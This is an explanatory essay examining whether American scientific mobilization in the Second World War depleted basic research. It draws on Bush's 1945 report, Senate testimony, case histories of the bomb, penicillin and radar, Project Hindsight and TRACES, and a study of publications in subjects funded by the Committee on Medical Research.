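# Did Mobilization for the Second World War Deplete Basic Science?

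## How American scientists were mobilized and what counted as basic research

Between 1940 and 1945 the United States government put most of the country's leading physicists, and about half of its leading chemists, to work on weapons, military equipment and medicine. Near the end of the war Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed most of this civilian research, warned that war research had drawn on discoveries made before the war, while few people had been making new ones or training to do so. The worry resembles that of a farm family eating its seed corn, the grain it needs to plant the next crop.

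The warning mattered politically because the case for federal funding of basic research relied on it. There are three main views on whether it was true. The first is that the war did deplete American science. The second is that the war left later science richer than it would otherwise have been. The third is that knowledge cannot be used up, and that the only real losses were people and time.

### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

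Before the war, the federal government funded very little research outside agriculture. The economists Gross and Sampat (2020) write in *America, Jump-started* that philanthropic foundations and industry supported most academic science, and that many academics preferred this because they feared public money would influence the direction of their work. Bush (1945), in *Science the Endless Frontier*, estimated that colleges and universities spent only $31 million on research in 1940, compared with $240 million in industry and $69 million in government.

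Bush had been dean of engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and since 1939 he had headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research body. When Germany invaded France in May 1940, he concluded that the United States was dangerously unprepared for a war it would probably have to fight. On 12 June he took President Franklin Roosevelt a proposal of six bullet points, which Roosevelt approved in ten minutes, according to the Carnegie Institution. The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) was created on 27 June with no staff and eight members, including the presidents of MIT and Harvard. At its first meeting, on 2 July, the members decided to pay universities and firms to do the research rather than build their own laboratories, a radical step for the federal government in 1940.

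Within a year NDRC had started more than 200 contracts, but its limits had begun to show. It could pay for research on a device but had little scope to develop the device for manufacture. It had no medical program, although disease had killed more American servicemen than battle in nearly every earlier war. It also could not coordinate well with the military's own laboratories. Roosevelt (1941), in *Executive Order 8807*, addressed these gaps on 28 June 1941 by placing NDRC inside a larger Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with a new Committee on Medical Research (CMR) beside it. Bush became director of OSRD. Apart from a catch-all clause at the end, every duty Roosevelt gave the new office concerned the defense of America or its allies, and none called for advancing science for its own sake.

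OSRD's system depended on contracts, and Gross and Sampat (2022) describe how these were made in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*. Each began with a military problem raised by the armed services, an Allied government or OSRD's own scientists. One of OSRD's specialist sections then drew up a plan of work, with possible contractors and an estimate of cost and time. The committee voted on these proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. Staff chose contractors far more for speed and quality than for price, and favored laboratories that needed the fewest new people and the least new equipment. As a result, most of the money went to a small number of strong institutions.

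Work usually began on a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. The contract stated the problem in general terms, set a date for a final report, and left the method to the researchers. It ran for a short period, such as six months, on the informal understanding that OSRD would extend it if the work was going well. CMR instead started with proposals from laboratories, which committees of medical researchers graded, and it generally funded those with good grades. Under either procedure, scientists had a good deal of freedom in how they attacked a problem but much less in deciding which problems were worth attacking, because that depended on the war.

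Some of the problems were very narrow. Kline and Dexter (2016), in *Secret Weapons, Forgotten Sacrifices*, describe projects they found in National Archives files, which included an explosive that could be baked into bread and ultraviolet beacons that let a pilot land at night on a runway the enemy could not see. The beacons passed their flight tests in August 1942, but the Army Air Forces then decided they did not need that much secrecy.

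OSRD's annual spending rose from $6.2 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 1941 to more than $142 million two years later, and peaked at $167.5 million in the year to June 1945, according to Gross and Sampat's *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (2021). The peak was more than five times what all American colleges and universities had spent on research in 1940, without adjusting for wartime inflation. In total, OSRD spent about $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts. Radar was the largest program, followed by rockets. MIT's Radiation Laboratory, the center of the radar work, employed over 4,000 people at its peak. All of medicine received about $25 million. These totals leave out nearly all of the cost of the atomic bomb, which began as an OSRD project but was taken over by the Army in 1943 as part of the Manhattan Project.

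It is hard to say how many scientists were mobilized, because the available counts measure different things. OSRD's own staff never numbered much more than 1,500, and the researchers stayed on the payrolls of universities and firms. An editor's note to Bush's *As We May Think* (1945), a magazine article on the future of information, credited him with coordinating some six thousand leading scientists. Gross and Sampat write of tens of thousands, presumably including many less prominent people. Shares are more informative than these totals. By October 1941, two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, OSRD research involved 78 percent of the top physicists and 52 percent of the top chemists listed in *American Men of Science*, the standard directory of the time.

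The armed forces took other scientists as soldiers and sailors. In *Scientists in Uniform, World War II*, an Army survey that counted engineers as scientists, Delo (1948) judged that probably fewer than 50,000 had served. For comparison, a presidential board put the number of research scientists in the country at 137,000 shortly after the war. Of the 15,157 people who told Delo about their military service, 23 percent said the services had made no use of their technical skills, and nearly 14 percent more said the use had been poor. So the war moved some scientists from their own research to other research, where they kept learning and sometimes published their work afterwards, while others did no science for years.

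### Bush's report of July 1945

On 17 November 1944 Roosevelt wrote to Bush with four questions about the peace. He asked how the government could publish wartime scientific findings without harming military security, how the wartime work in medicine could continue, what the government should do to aid research in public and private organizations, and how the country could find and train young scientists so that research would go on at something like its wartime level. Bush gave the questions to four advisory committees. W. W. Palmer led the one on medicine, Isaiah Bowman the one on science and the public welfare, Henry Allen Moe the one on scientific talent, and Irvin Stewart the one on publication. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Bush delivered his report, *Science the Endless Frontier*, to President Harry Truman on 5 July, with the committees' much longer reports as appendices. Roosevelt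 had not asked whether the war had harmed science, but Bush raised the matter himself in his remark that the nation had been living on its fat. His main proposal was a new federal foundation to pay for basic research. Bush was better placed than almost anyone to know what American scientists had done over the previous five years, though he was hardly a neutral witness, since he headed the wartime system, was president of a private research institution and advocated a peacetime successor to the wartime system.

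### Basic and applied research

The dispute depends on a distinction that Bush drew in that report. He defined basic research as research "performed without thought of practical ends." It yields general knowledge of nature and its laws, which may help with many practical problems without fully solving any of them. Applied research provides the full answer to a specific practical problem. Bush called the results of basic research "scientific capital", a fund from which all practical applications must draw. Later writers gave the name "linear model" to the wider view that basic research comes first, followed by applied research, development and then products.

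The proximity fuze is a clear wartime case of applied research, since everyone involved knew what it had to do and nobody had to discover a new law of nature to make it work. An ordinary anti-aircraft shell explodes on contact or after a set time, and usually misses. OSRD's contractors set out to build a tiny radio set that would fit inside the shell, sense a nearby aircraft and set off the charge at the right moment. In a foreword to the official history of OSRD, Baxter's *Scientists Against Time* (1968), Bush recalled that the glass tubes and wiring weighed an ounce or two but would press down on their support with the force of a ton when the shell was fired.

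Basic research under OSRD is much harder to find. The best example is the early work on nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, which physicists in Europe had discovered only in 1938 and 1939. NDRC gave several universities contracts to find out, among other things, which elements and isotopes would split. Gross and Sampat call this basic science and note that it was unusual for an agency that otherwise paid mostly for applied work. It does not quite meet Bush's definition, though, because while the physicists were learning general facts about the atomic nucleus, the government was paying them to find out whether a bomb was possible.

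Bush defined basic research by its motive, but one can equally well classify research by what it finds, and the choice affects any verdict on the war years. Bush also held that research "ceases to be basic" when its backers want immediate results and offer only short-term support. By that rule, a six-month contract on a military problem could hardly ever count as basic research, whatever the scientists discovered, so almost by definition OSRD did very little of it. Someone who looks at the discoveries themselves may well find more. Bush knew that the line was blurred in places, and he described much of the peacetime science in government agencies as intermediate between basic and applied research, since it served practical goals through long and fundamental investigation.

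### Four things a war might deplete

People who claim or deny that the war "used up" science may have any of at least four meanings in mind.

- The total of known results is everything that scientists have established so far. Fission belongs to it, and physicists knew no less about fission after the Army had built a bomb on it.
- The backlog is the part of that total whose practical uses nobody has yet worked out. Penicillin sat there for more than a decade after Alexander Fleming's discovery of 1928, until researchers and drug firms turned it into a medicine that factories could make in bulk.
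- The yearly flow is what researchers add to the total in a given year. Many of the leaders of radar development had been studying the atomic nucleus before the war, and whatever they would have found out about it in 1942 is missing from that year's flow.
- The supply of trained people consists of those able to do original research, together with the students on their way to joining them. A chemistry student who went into the Army in 1943 instead of starting a doctorate is a loss to it, for some years or for good.

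The backlog of unused results, the total of known results, the flow of new results and the supply of trained scientists can move in opposite directions. In a year when engineers put more old results to use than researchers add new ones, the backlog shrinks, although the total still grows. (This assumes that a result leaves the backlog once someone has found a use for it, which is doubtful for a result with many uses.) The flow can hold up for a while after students stop entering the field, because established scientists go on working. It can also collapse while the number of trained people holds steady, if they are all busy with something else. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Vannevar Bush's chief deputies, described something close to this in 1947, when he wrote that advances in pure science, an older name for basic research, had mostly stopped during the war.

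Each of the four therefore needs its own test. Counts of published papers are evidence about the yearly flow, and counts of degrees are evidence about the supply of trained people. The backlog is the hardest to measure, because nobody keeps a list of discoveries that have not yet been used. It has to be judged indirectly, from what the makers of radar, penicillin and the bomb said they had drawn on, and from whether the fields they drew on later stalled or grew.

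## The case that the war lived off earlier science

Vannevar Bush expected the war to harm science well before 1945, when he asked for public money to repair the damage. The worry helped his case, but he did not invent it for that purpose. In 1942 Time's *Science Hush-Hushed* described a disagreement among scientists over whether the war was good for research. One at the University of California thought that two more years of war would bring as much progress in various fields as ten years of peacetime work. Scientists at Bell Telephone thought that the peacetime research many industries had shelved would have led to great advances within five years anyway. Bush granted that applied science would gain in the short term, but he expected a long-term loss because he believed that technology depended on basic research.

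### What the scientists said

Bush wrote in July 1945 that "we have been living on our fat," at the start of his chapter on returning scientists to peacetime work. For more than five years, he said, the government had put scientists onto many fairly narrow projects, which had taken them away from fundamental problems "to a greater extent than is generally appreciated." He meant this as a statement of fact, not a complaint. He added that the war work had also produced a great deal of experience in applying science, much of which would be useful in peacetime.

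In his chapter on medicine, Bush reported that deaths from disease in the Army had fallen from 14.1 per thousand in the First World War to 0.6 per thousand in the Second. He thought such advances had been possible only because of a "large backlog of scientific data" from basic research before the war. Time's *Bigger Better U.S. Science* went further, saying that the United States was on the brink of scientific bankruptcy because it had used up its backlog. Bush did not go that far in either chapter. His claim that the wartime advances had needed the backlog leaves open how much of it remained.

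Isidor Rabi, the chairman of physics at Columbia University, came closer to saying that little remained. He had spent the war working on radar, and he published his view in the *Atlantic Monthly* in October 1945. In a passage that *Time* quoted, he wrote that a physicist returning from the war had no great pile of new literature to read, because the last words on his subject were more or less the ones in his dusty files. Rabi distinguished the science of physics, which extends people's understanding of nature, from the use of its results to meet material needs, which he called the "inheritance of technology." He warned, "If the science of physics lags, the inheritance of technology is soon spent." He believed the war had already made further substantial progress depend on new physics.

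Two of the most detailed statements are in the Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *Hearings on Science Legislation* (1945), which record testimony from the same month on bills to set up a national science foundation. A. N. Richards, who had chaired CMR, the medical arm of OSRD, since 1941, told the senators that people had often said, and should keep saying, that "during the war we have been spending our scientific capital." Three days later Henry Smyth, who chaired physics at Princeton and had written the War Department's public report on the atomic bomb, described the previous five years as a time of "almost complete stagnation in fundamental science." He concluded that the source of future scientific developments had run dry.

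That autumn, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, told Congress even more bluntly that what had happened during the war was not science, according to Time's *Terribly More Terrible*. He said its spirit had been one of "frantic and rather ruthless exploitation of the known."

These were some of the best-informed people in the country, and they agreed closely. But they had worked in the same system, and most of them wanted the same thing from Congress. Smyth told the senators that he had not prepared his testimony with Karl Compton, the president of MIT, who had just spoken, although they would find much of it almost identical. Richards's testimony perhaps deserves the most weight, since he was playing down his own committee's work. He could have used its successes to argue for a permanent CMR. Instead he told the senators that it would be disastrous to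 model the new foundation on the committee, because nearly all it had done was develop other people's discoveries.

In these statements, the men spoke of fat, capital, an inheritance and a fountainhead, but not of seed corn, which is best treated as a later label for the same fear. The phrase was familiar in American science policy by 1981, when the computer scientist Peter Denning published a letter called "Eating Our Seed Corn" about universities losing computer science researchers to industry. It covers young scientists as naturally as discoveries, which is an advantage over Bush's talk of capital.

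### The argument in steps

Put together, the statements amount to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The weapons and medicines of the war came from results that scientists had reached before it.
2. The people who would have produced the next set of results spent the war on applied work.
3. Europe, which had supplied much of the basic science that Americans put to use, could not fill the gap.
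4. New applications would therefore run short at some later date.

The claims about where the weapons came from and what the scientists did are factual, and historians can check them. The claim about Europe is partly a forecast, because it depends on how long European science would take to recover. The shortage is entirely a forecast, and neither Bush nor Rabi nor Smyth said when it would begin or how large it would be.

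There is little doubt that scientists left basic research in large numbers. Most of the leading physicists were already on OSRD projects before Pearl Harbor, and Richards counted 5,431 investigators on CMR contracts alone, of whom 1,682 were physicians or held other high degrees. In *Scientific Manpower*, an address to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1950, Smyth recalled that the first members of a project recruited people they knew, who then brought in their own friends and former students. Recruiters from every project told scientists that basic research was unimportant, and nobody told them the opposite, so it became "psychologically almost impossible" to continue it. Smyth dated the start of the scientists' war to the summer or fall of 1940 and said it reached full mobilization during 1942 and lasted about three years after that, so the interruption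 was severe but fairly short.

Mobilization also hampered scientists who stayed in some kind of research. Bush acknowledged that OSRD had kept groups of scientists largely ignorant of one another's work to preserve secrecy, and that this had blocked the exchange of ideas that good research depends on. In several cases, different groups independently made the same discovery.

Bush argued that the country could "no longer count on ravaged Europe" for fundamental knowledge. In the nineteenth century, he wrote, American mechanical ingenuity had built largely on the discoveries of European scientists, and Americans had gone on putting much of their best effort into applying what others found. Smyth made the same point about his own field, nuclear physics, where the greatest discoveries between 1920 and 1940, including those behind the bomb, had come more from Europe than from the United States.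 He thought Americans should ponder why, since Europe's lead showed that money and equipment do not automatically produce discoveries.

European laboratories did suffer damage. But Bush treats Europe as a source of knowledge for the United States, and scientists had crossed the Atlantic too. By 1940, Albert Einstein, Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner were all living in the United States. American universities could therefore draw on part of what Europe had lost as soon as the war ended, so the gap was smaller than Bush's phrase suggests.

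The scientists wrote mostly about the remaining premise, that the war's products came from earlier science. It is much truer of some products than of others.

### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb fits the argument best. In 1934 Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought they had made a new, heavier element. At the end of 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that the uranium nucleus had instead split into lighter pieces, and they published the result early in 1939. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the splitting, which Frisch named fission, and saw that it would release a lot of energy. Niels Bohr, working with John Wheeler at Princeton, then traced the effect to a rare form of uranium, uranium-235. He warned colleagues that it could make a bomb, though only with "the entire efforts of a nation."

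Mills and Mills (2020), in *The Science Before the War*, use this sequence to argue that wartime technology grew out of research that nobody had directed toward a practical goal. By the time war broke out in Europe, a French team had also published results showing that a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus sets off others, was a real possibility. The government became involved afterwards, when Einstein's letter to Roosevelt led to an advisory committee on uranium, which came under Bush's National Defense Research Committee in 1940. Bush doubted that a bomb was feasible until the evidence changed his mind. Roosevelt approved a full-scale effort in June 1942, and American aircraft dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945, less than seven years after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment.

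The short interval between discovery and use may provide the best argument for depletion. In his 1950 address, Smyth said that in the Second World War the makers of weapons had, for the first time in history, come "close to the limit of our basic knowledge." They had used discoveries less than five years old in the bomb and in other weapons. If engineers use discoveries almost as fast as scientists make them, there cannot be much of a backlog, and a five-year gap in discovery should be felt soon afterwards. If engineers in a field rely on discoveries fifty years old, the same gap could go unnoticed for decades.

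But Smyth's figure of five years does not fit fission, which had been known for longer than that when the bombs fell. Plutonium, the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb, does fit, since chemists and physicists at Berkeley identified it early in 1941. By then, however, the government was already paying for uranium research, so plutonium was not part of the knowledge scientists had built up before mobilization. The builders of the bomb had to add to basic knowledge of the nucleus while drawing on it, because what physicists knew in 1939 suggested a bomb but was far from sufficient to design one.

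Smyth also supported his call for more basic research by saying that the weapons program had already used postwar discoveries, though he could not give examples because they were secret. If he was right, nuclear physicists began supplying new results that weapons designers wanted within five years of the war's end. This is good evidence that basic research was useful, but it does little to show that the war had left a lasting shortage of it.

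In January 1946, a speaker told a meeting of electrical engineers that the surplus of basic knowledge about the nucleus was "largely used up," with the bomb as the dividend, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Today in Science History's *World War II Quotes*. He was looking ahead to nuclear power stations, and he warned that economic atomic power was a new and difficult project that engineers could not simply extrapolate from work on the bomb. His warning suggests that people who called knowledge of the nucleus exhausted meant that it could support no further uses without new research.

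### Penicillin and other medicines

Penicillin had gone undeveloped for much longer. Alexander Fleming noticed in London in 1928 that a mold had killed bacteria in one of his dishes, and in 1929 he published this and suggested that the substance might be useful in treatment. Between 1939 and early 1941, Howard Florey's group at Oxford began to purify it and to show that it worked in patients. Britain could not spare the people or the factories to go further, so Florey went to the United States in July 1941 with a manuscript describing partial success in a few cases.

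Richards gave the Senate Committee on Military Affairs a first-hand account of what followed. In October 1941 Bush called representatives of four drug firms to his office. One was enthusiastic and the others cautious, and Richards remembered it as a gamble. In December the heads of the companies agreed to put research teams on the problem and to share information through CMR. Small amounts of penicillin arrived early in 1942, and for about a year the firms gave it away to doctors chosen to test it. One company had donated more than $80,000 worth by February 1943, when the government began to pay $200 per million units. The War Production Board later brought in enough manufacturers to supply the American and British forces before the Normandy landings of June 1944.

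Penicillin reached mass production about fifteen years after Fleming's discovery, and the American effort took up less than three of those years. Richards concluded that without Fleming there would have been nothing to develop, and that without the war's resources the development would not have happened as it did. He also doubted that Fleming would have made the discovery under a wartime contract, since it began with an accidental contamination and took him away from the main course of his research.

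Richards told similar stories about other medical successes. A German laboratory had first made the insecticide DDT 71 years earlier, out of chemical curiosity, and nobody showed that it killed insects until Swiss researchers tried it on potato fields shortly before or early in the war. A sample reached the United States in 1942. The work on blood products grew out of more recent research. When the Navy wanted something less bulky than dried plasma, the request went to a chemist who had spent years studying proteins for their own sake. He quickly produced a solution of albumin, one of the proteins in plasma, at five times its natural concentration. His group went on to make sponges that stopped bleeding and a preparation that protected people against measles.

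Malaria is the most useful case for the depletion view because it shows what happened when the backlog of earlier science did not contain what the military wanted. American forces held the disease down with prewar knowledge of mosquitoes, the existing drug atabrine, and DDT. OSRD also funded a search for a drug that would make people immune to the bite of an infected mosquito. A hundred chemists made new compounds, biologists tested them on animals, and doctors tried those that passed on volunteers they had deliberately infected. By October 1945 researchers had studied more than 13,000 compounds. The best improved on existing drugs but, like them, suppressed malaria without preventing or curing it. Richards offered this as an example of "the difficulty of making discoveries to order." He thought a Manhattan Project for cancer would fail too, because nobody had yet done for cancer what Hahn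 and Strassmann did for atomic energy.

This shows that money and organization cannot always make up for a missing discovery, but not that the war had used up the backlog of medical discoveries. The missing malaria drug had never been in that backlog, and DDT had been in the chemical literature for some 65 years before anyone saw that it could kill insects. Chemists may well have had other compounds with undiscovered uses in 1945. Nobody could have counted them, which is a serious difficulty for the claim that the backlog was nearly gone.

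### Radar and the cavity magnetron

The basic science behind radar was older than most of the people who built it. James Clerk Maxwell set out a mathematical theory of electricity and magnetism in 1864, and Heinrich Hertz confirmed the existence of the electromagnetic waves it predicted in the late 1880s. Guglielmo Marconi sent such waves over long distances, and by the 1920s the vacuum tube had helped make radio a mass medium.

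Radar in Britain grew out of official interest in a "death ray." As Mills and Mills tell it, the Air Ministry offered a thousand pounds in 1935 for one that could kill a sheep at a hundred yards. Officials asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, whether this was practical. His assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated how much radio energy it would take to raise a person's temperature to 105 degrees Fahrenheit from a kilometer away, using eight pints of water to represent the person's blood. No existing transmitter could produce nearly that much. But Wilkins had once heard post office workers complain that passing aircraft disturbed their radio signals, and he suggested using reflected waves to find aircraft instead. Watson-Watt combined this idea with his own method for locating thunderstorms. When war came, a network of radar stations called Chain Home was operating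 along the British coast.

Engineers could produce powerful radio signals only at long wavelengths, so Chain Home needed very large aerials and the positions it gave could be wrong by miles. Accurate radar that would fit in an aircraft needed a strong source of much shorter waves. John Randall and Harry Boot built one at the University of Birmingham in February 1940, while working on a contract for the British navy. Their cavity magnetron was a copper block with a ring of holes cut around a central chamber. A heated rod in the middle gave off electrons, and a magnet bent their paths so that they swept past the openings of the holes. This made electric currents oscillate in each hole, somewhat as air vibrates when someone blows across the top of a bottle. The size of the holes fixed the wavelength at about ten centimeters.

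The cavity magnetron was largely an engineering advance. Simpler magnetrons had existed since about 1920, and inventors at Stanford had already used resonating cavities in a different tube, the klystron. Randall and Boot combined the two ideas and got far more power than anyone had managed at the same wavelength. They discovered no new law of nature, and a proper theory of why the device worked so well came only later. A British mission took one to the United States in September 1940, and it became the basis of the work at MIT's Radiation Laboratory.

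Radar's reliance on prewar science does little to support the idea that the war used that science up. Engineers had been drawing on Maxwell's theory for half a century, for telegraphy and then for broadcasting, and it was as useful in 1945 as it had been in 1895. The lack of a powerful tube held radar back in 1939, and two physicists with a naval contract solved that problem in a few months. Their success is hard to reconcile with the view that applied research only uses up what basic research has provided. Rabi's claim that further progress had to wait for new physics looks weakest for radar, the field he worked in during the war.

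### Project Hindsight and TRACES

Another problem with all three histories is that anyone telling them has to choose where to begin. Mills and Mills start the history of the bomb in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles jiggling in water under his microscope. Einstein explained the motion in 1905, which helped to establish that matter is made of atoms. They start the history of the computer with George Boole's algebra of logic, published in 1847, which Claude Shannon applied to electrical switches ninety years later. These connections are real, but historians can trace almost any machine to basic science if they start early enough, and will find mostly engineers if they start late enough.

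In the 1960s two federal agencies sponsored attempts to replace such histories with counts, and the results were almost exactly opposite. The Defense Department's attempt was Project Hindsight, led by Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who published its main results in the journal *Science* in 1967. Teams of scientists and engineers identified what made about twenty weapons systems, including missiles, a torpedo and a transport aircraft, better than the equipment they had replaced. The teams then traced each improvement back to what they called events. An event was a piece of research or early development, with a definite beginning and end, that produced important new knowledge or showed that a new engineering idea would work.

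The teams identified 710 events. They classed 91 percent as technology and 9 percent as science, and nearly all of the science had been aimed at some practical need. Only 0.3 percent of the total, or about two events, came from research with no practical aim. This figure was startling to anyone who had accepted Bush's account of basic research as the source of all practical applications.

The National Science Foundation, which Congress had created in 1950 to pay for basic research, sponsored a reply of sorts, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, or TRACES. The Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute carried out the study and published it in 1968. The study examined the events that had led to five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, the magnetic ceramics called ferrites, and matrix isolation, a way of trapping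 short-lived molecules in a frozen solid so that chemists can study them. It sorted about 340 key events by the purpose of the work. Roughly 70 percent were "nonmission" research, which scientists had done for the sake of knowledge, without regard to an application. Another 20 percent were research with a practical mission, and 10 percent were development.

Some of the difference comes from the choice of cases. The electron microscope is more likely than a new torpedo to lead back to a physics department. Hindsight also compared each weapon with its predecessor, so it did not count any science that both of them used. Each agency got a result that suited it fairly well, since Defense officials could point to the value of research directed at their own needs and the Foundation to the value of the research it paid for.

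But how far back each study looked probably matters most. Hindsight's teams went back about twenty years, to 1945. The TRACES researchers went back fifty years or more when the research led them that far, and they found that nonmission research was most frequent between twenty and thirty years before the innovation. About nine tenths of it was complete ten years before the innovation. If this is typical, Hindsight's teams stopped just short of the period when most of the basic research would have been done. Sherwin and Isenson wrote that if they had counted every use of Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations, these would have swamped all the recent events. They suspected that science contributes to practical work mostly through old, well-organized knowledge that engineers learn from textbooks.

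The products of the Second World War show how much the cutoff matters. A search going back twenty years from the magnetron in 1940 would find vacuum tubes, thunderstorm detectors and other engineering, but not Maxwell or Hertz. Even a fifty-year search would just miss Hertz. A twenty-year search from the bomb would find Fermi, Hahn and Strassmann, and Meitner and Frisch, and would make basic research look indispensable.

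Neither study shows how much basic research a country needs, because both began with successes and worked backwards. They left out research that led nowhere, and they could not establish whether someone else would have made a given discovery a few years later. They do, however, suggest different dates for the shortage that Bush and Smyth predicted. Hindsight's figures suggest that weapons designers in the 1950s would barely have noticed that physicists had stopped doing undirected research between 1940 and 1945. The TRACES figures suggest that the effects would have been felt mainly twenty to thirty years after the missed research, between about 1960 and 1975, which left scientists plenty of time to make the missing discoveries.

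## The case that war research enriched later science

Several historians and economists think that the war contributed a great deal to basic science. In their view, scientists came out of it with better instruments, cheap surplus equipment, experience of large teams, new problems to study and a government willing to fund their research. The forecast of a shortage, by contrast, assumed that applied work uses the results of basic research and contributes little to it.

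Some physicists held this view but also feared that the war had depleted basic science. Henry Smyth drafted a plan in July 1944 for a large shared laboratory that would repeat the success of the wartime projects, and in October 1945 he told the Senate that fundamental science had almost stagnated. His Princeton colleague John Wheeler asked in December 1945 how the country could "replenish the scientific capital on which it drew so heavily during the war." Six months earlier, Wheeler had proposed that Army bombers carry experiments to 40,000 feet to study cosmic rays, the fast particles that reach the Earth from space.

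### What physicists brought back from war work

In *Physics Between War and Peace*, the historian Peter Galison (1988) found that four leading physics departments, at Harvard, Princeton, Berkeley and Stanford, began planning to expand during the war. At Harvard, Edwin Kemble wrote in December 1944 that physicists had largely solved the problems of atomic structure that had occupied the department since the First World War. He thought further work on them would bring diminishing returns and that the department should turn to the atomic nucleus and solid materials. If he was right, the war interrupted some research that was already running out of important questions.

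Much of the help came as equipment and materials. The federal government passed on hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of surplus machinery to civilian users. At Berkeley, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, approved $250,000 in surplus radar sets for one particle accelerator and $203,000 in surplus capacitors for another. By July 1946, a Princeton team was in New Mexico, preparing to send cosmic-ray instruments 100 miles up on a captured German V-2 rocket. As late as 1960, physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island got armor plate meant for Navy cruisers and used it in experiments on neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything.

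In 1939 a French group began a systematic study of air showers, the bursts of particles that cosmic rays set off in the atmosphere, but physicists did not take it up again until the late 1940s. Although few results about air showers appeared in between, physicists' instruments improved rapidly. Bruno Rossi spent part of the interval at Los Alamos, where he led the group that built particle detectors and used very fast timing circuits to study the neutrons from a small reactor. After the war he built on those circuits to study cosmic rays.

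Techniques developed in war research soon reached other physicists. By 1947 the military had declassified 270 technical reports from Los Alamos, and Princeton mailed nearly 300 copies of a lecture series on the new electronics to physicists around the country. Scientists used wartime microwave equipment in accelerators, in radio astronomy and to study molecules.

The war also changed how physicists worked. Smyth recalled that forty years earlier a physicist had usually built his own apparatus, run it alone and published alone. Cyclotrons, the large accelerators of the 1930s, had already begun to require teams. The war projects went much further, with theorists, experimenters and engineers working together under a clear leader. Galison argues that physicists took these projects as a model for peacetime research. Princeton physicists and their colleagues in the Northeast used that model when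 they planned Brookhaven. But a colleague reported that one Princeton physicist, who wanted to work on particles, was wary of the highest energies if the engineering "must come out of his hide."

Military funding may have mattered more than any of this. Fortun and Schweber (1994), in *Scientists and the state*, argue that the Second World War, unlike the First, changed science irreversibly because it convinced the American armed forces that national security depended on strong science and universities. The Navy, for example, promised $425,000 toward Harvard's new cyclotron. But this benefit came from a political decision about the value of scientists, and Congress or the Navy could in principle have paid for cyclotrons without a war, so Rossi's circuits are better evidence that the research itself enriched later science.

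Galison argues convincingly that physicists used what they had gained from the war. But his four departments were among the strongest in the country, and he concentrates on nuclear and particle physics, which benefited unusually heavily from the war. He does not try to estimate what physicists would have discovered if they had spent the war on their own research.

### The subjects that wartime medicine supported

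The evidence from medicine is closer to a measurement. In *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, Gross and Sampat (2025) examined whether subjects that CMR supported grew faster after the war than those it did not. They collected all 590 CMR contracts (573 with outside organizations and 17 with other government agencies) and 5.5 million publications in the natural and health sciences from 1930 to 1970. They then used a National Library of Medicine program to match the contracts and publications to a standard list of nearly 30,000 subjects, such as "Penicillins" and "Blood Proteins."

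In simplified form, their equation is:

$$Y_{mt} = \alpha_m + \delta_t + \beta_t C_m + \varepsilon_{mt}$$

Here $Y_{mt}$ is the number of publications on subject $m$ in year $t$, on a scale close to a logarithm. $C_m$ is 1 if the subject had any CMR contract and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_m$ accounts for lasting differences between subjects, and $\delta_t$ accounts for anything that raised or lowered publication in all subjects alike in a given year. The remaining variation is $\varepsilon_{mt}$. The main coefficient, $\beta_t$, measures how much more publication had grown between 1930 and year $t$ in supported subjects than in unsupported ones.

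Gross and Sampat made the comparison separately for "new" and "existing" subjects, meaning those with fewer or more publications in the 1930s than the median subject. NBER's summary, *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025), gives the main figures. Among new subjects, those with CMR support led by nearly 100 percent by the early 1950s and still led by about 60 percent decades after the war. Among existing subjects, the lead peaked at around 40 percent in 1946 and later fell to just below 20 percent. Supported subjects in the existing group had already been growing faster in the 1930s, so by 1970 they were roughly back to where they had been in 1940.

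The lasting effect was therefore in subjects that few people had studied before the war. The percentages exaggerate the growth in these subjects, because four extra papers are enough to double an output of four a year. But some of the growth was large in absolute terms. Researchers published no papers on penicillins in a typical prewar year, about 450 at the wartime peak, and roughly 150 a year afterwards. Research on malaria drugs, by contrast, rose during the war and then fell back, although malaria had been one of CMR's largest programs.

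Gross and Sampat also listed the five most studied new subjects to enter the literature in each year from 1939 to 1946. CMR had supported 18 of the 40 while funding less than 1 percent of the papers published in those years. But seven of the 18, including DDT, had entered the literature in 1939 or 1940, before CMR existed. This makes the finding weaker evidence of CMR's influence than it seems, since the committee's advisers may have been good at recognizing subjects that were about to grow anyway.

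To test whether the growth included basic research, Gross and Sampat sorted journals using two indexes from the early 1970s, one intended for basic life science and the other for clinical practice. In the new subjects, CMR support was associated with a long-run increase of 25 to 30 percent in clinical papers and 40 to 50 percent in basic ones. Two other ways of sorting the papers gave results in the same direction but of somewhat different sizes. This is a serious problem for the linear model, because applied contracts seem to have contributed to basic research. However, the sorting depends on where and how scientists published rather than why they did the work, so we cannot tell from it whether the later papers were basic by Bush's definition.

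### How a blood substitute opened a basic subject

The blood program shows how a contract for a practical product could enrich later science. Edwin Cohn, a chemist at Harvard Medical School, gave the Navy concentrated albumin as a substitute for dried plasma. To make it, his group had to separate plasma into its components on a large scale. The Red Cross collected the blood, and researchers at Wisconsin, Stanford, Columbia and MIT joined the work. Cohn's group ran a pilot plant alongside its laboratory, so the chemists could see whether a laboratory method would work in production.

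As Cohn noted in 1948, the Navy needed only the albumin, but the method separated other proteins too, and researchers could now study what each of them did in the body. The historian Angela Creager, whom Gross and Sampat cite, concluded that the program's techniques gave postwar scientists the technical framework for a productive field of research on blood. Some of Cohn's wartime links with blood banks and drug companies also lasted and supported his later work.

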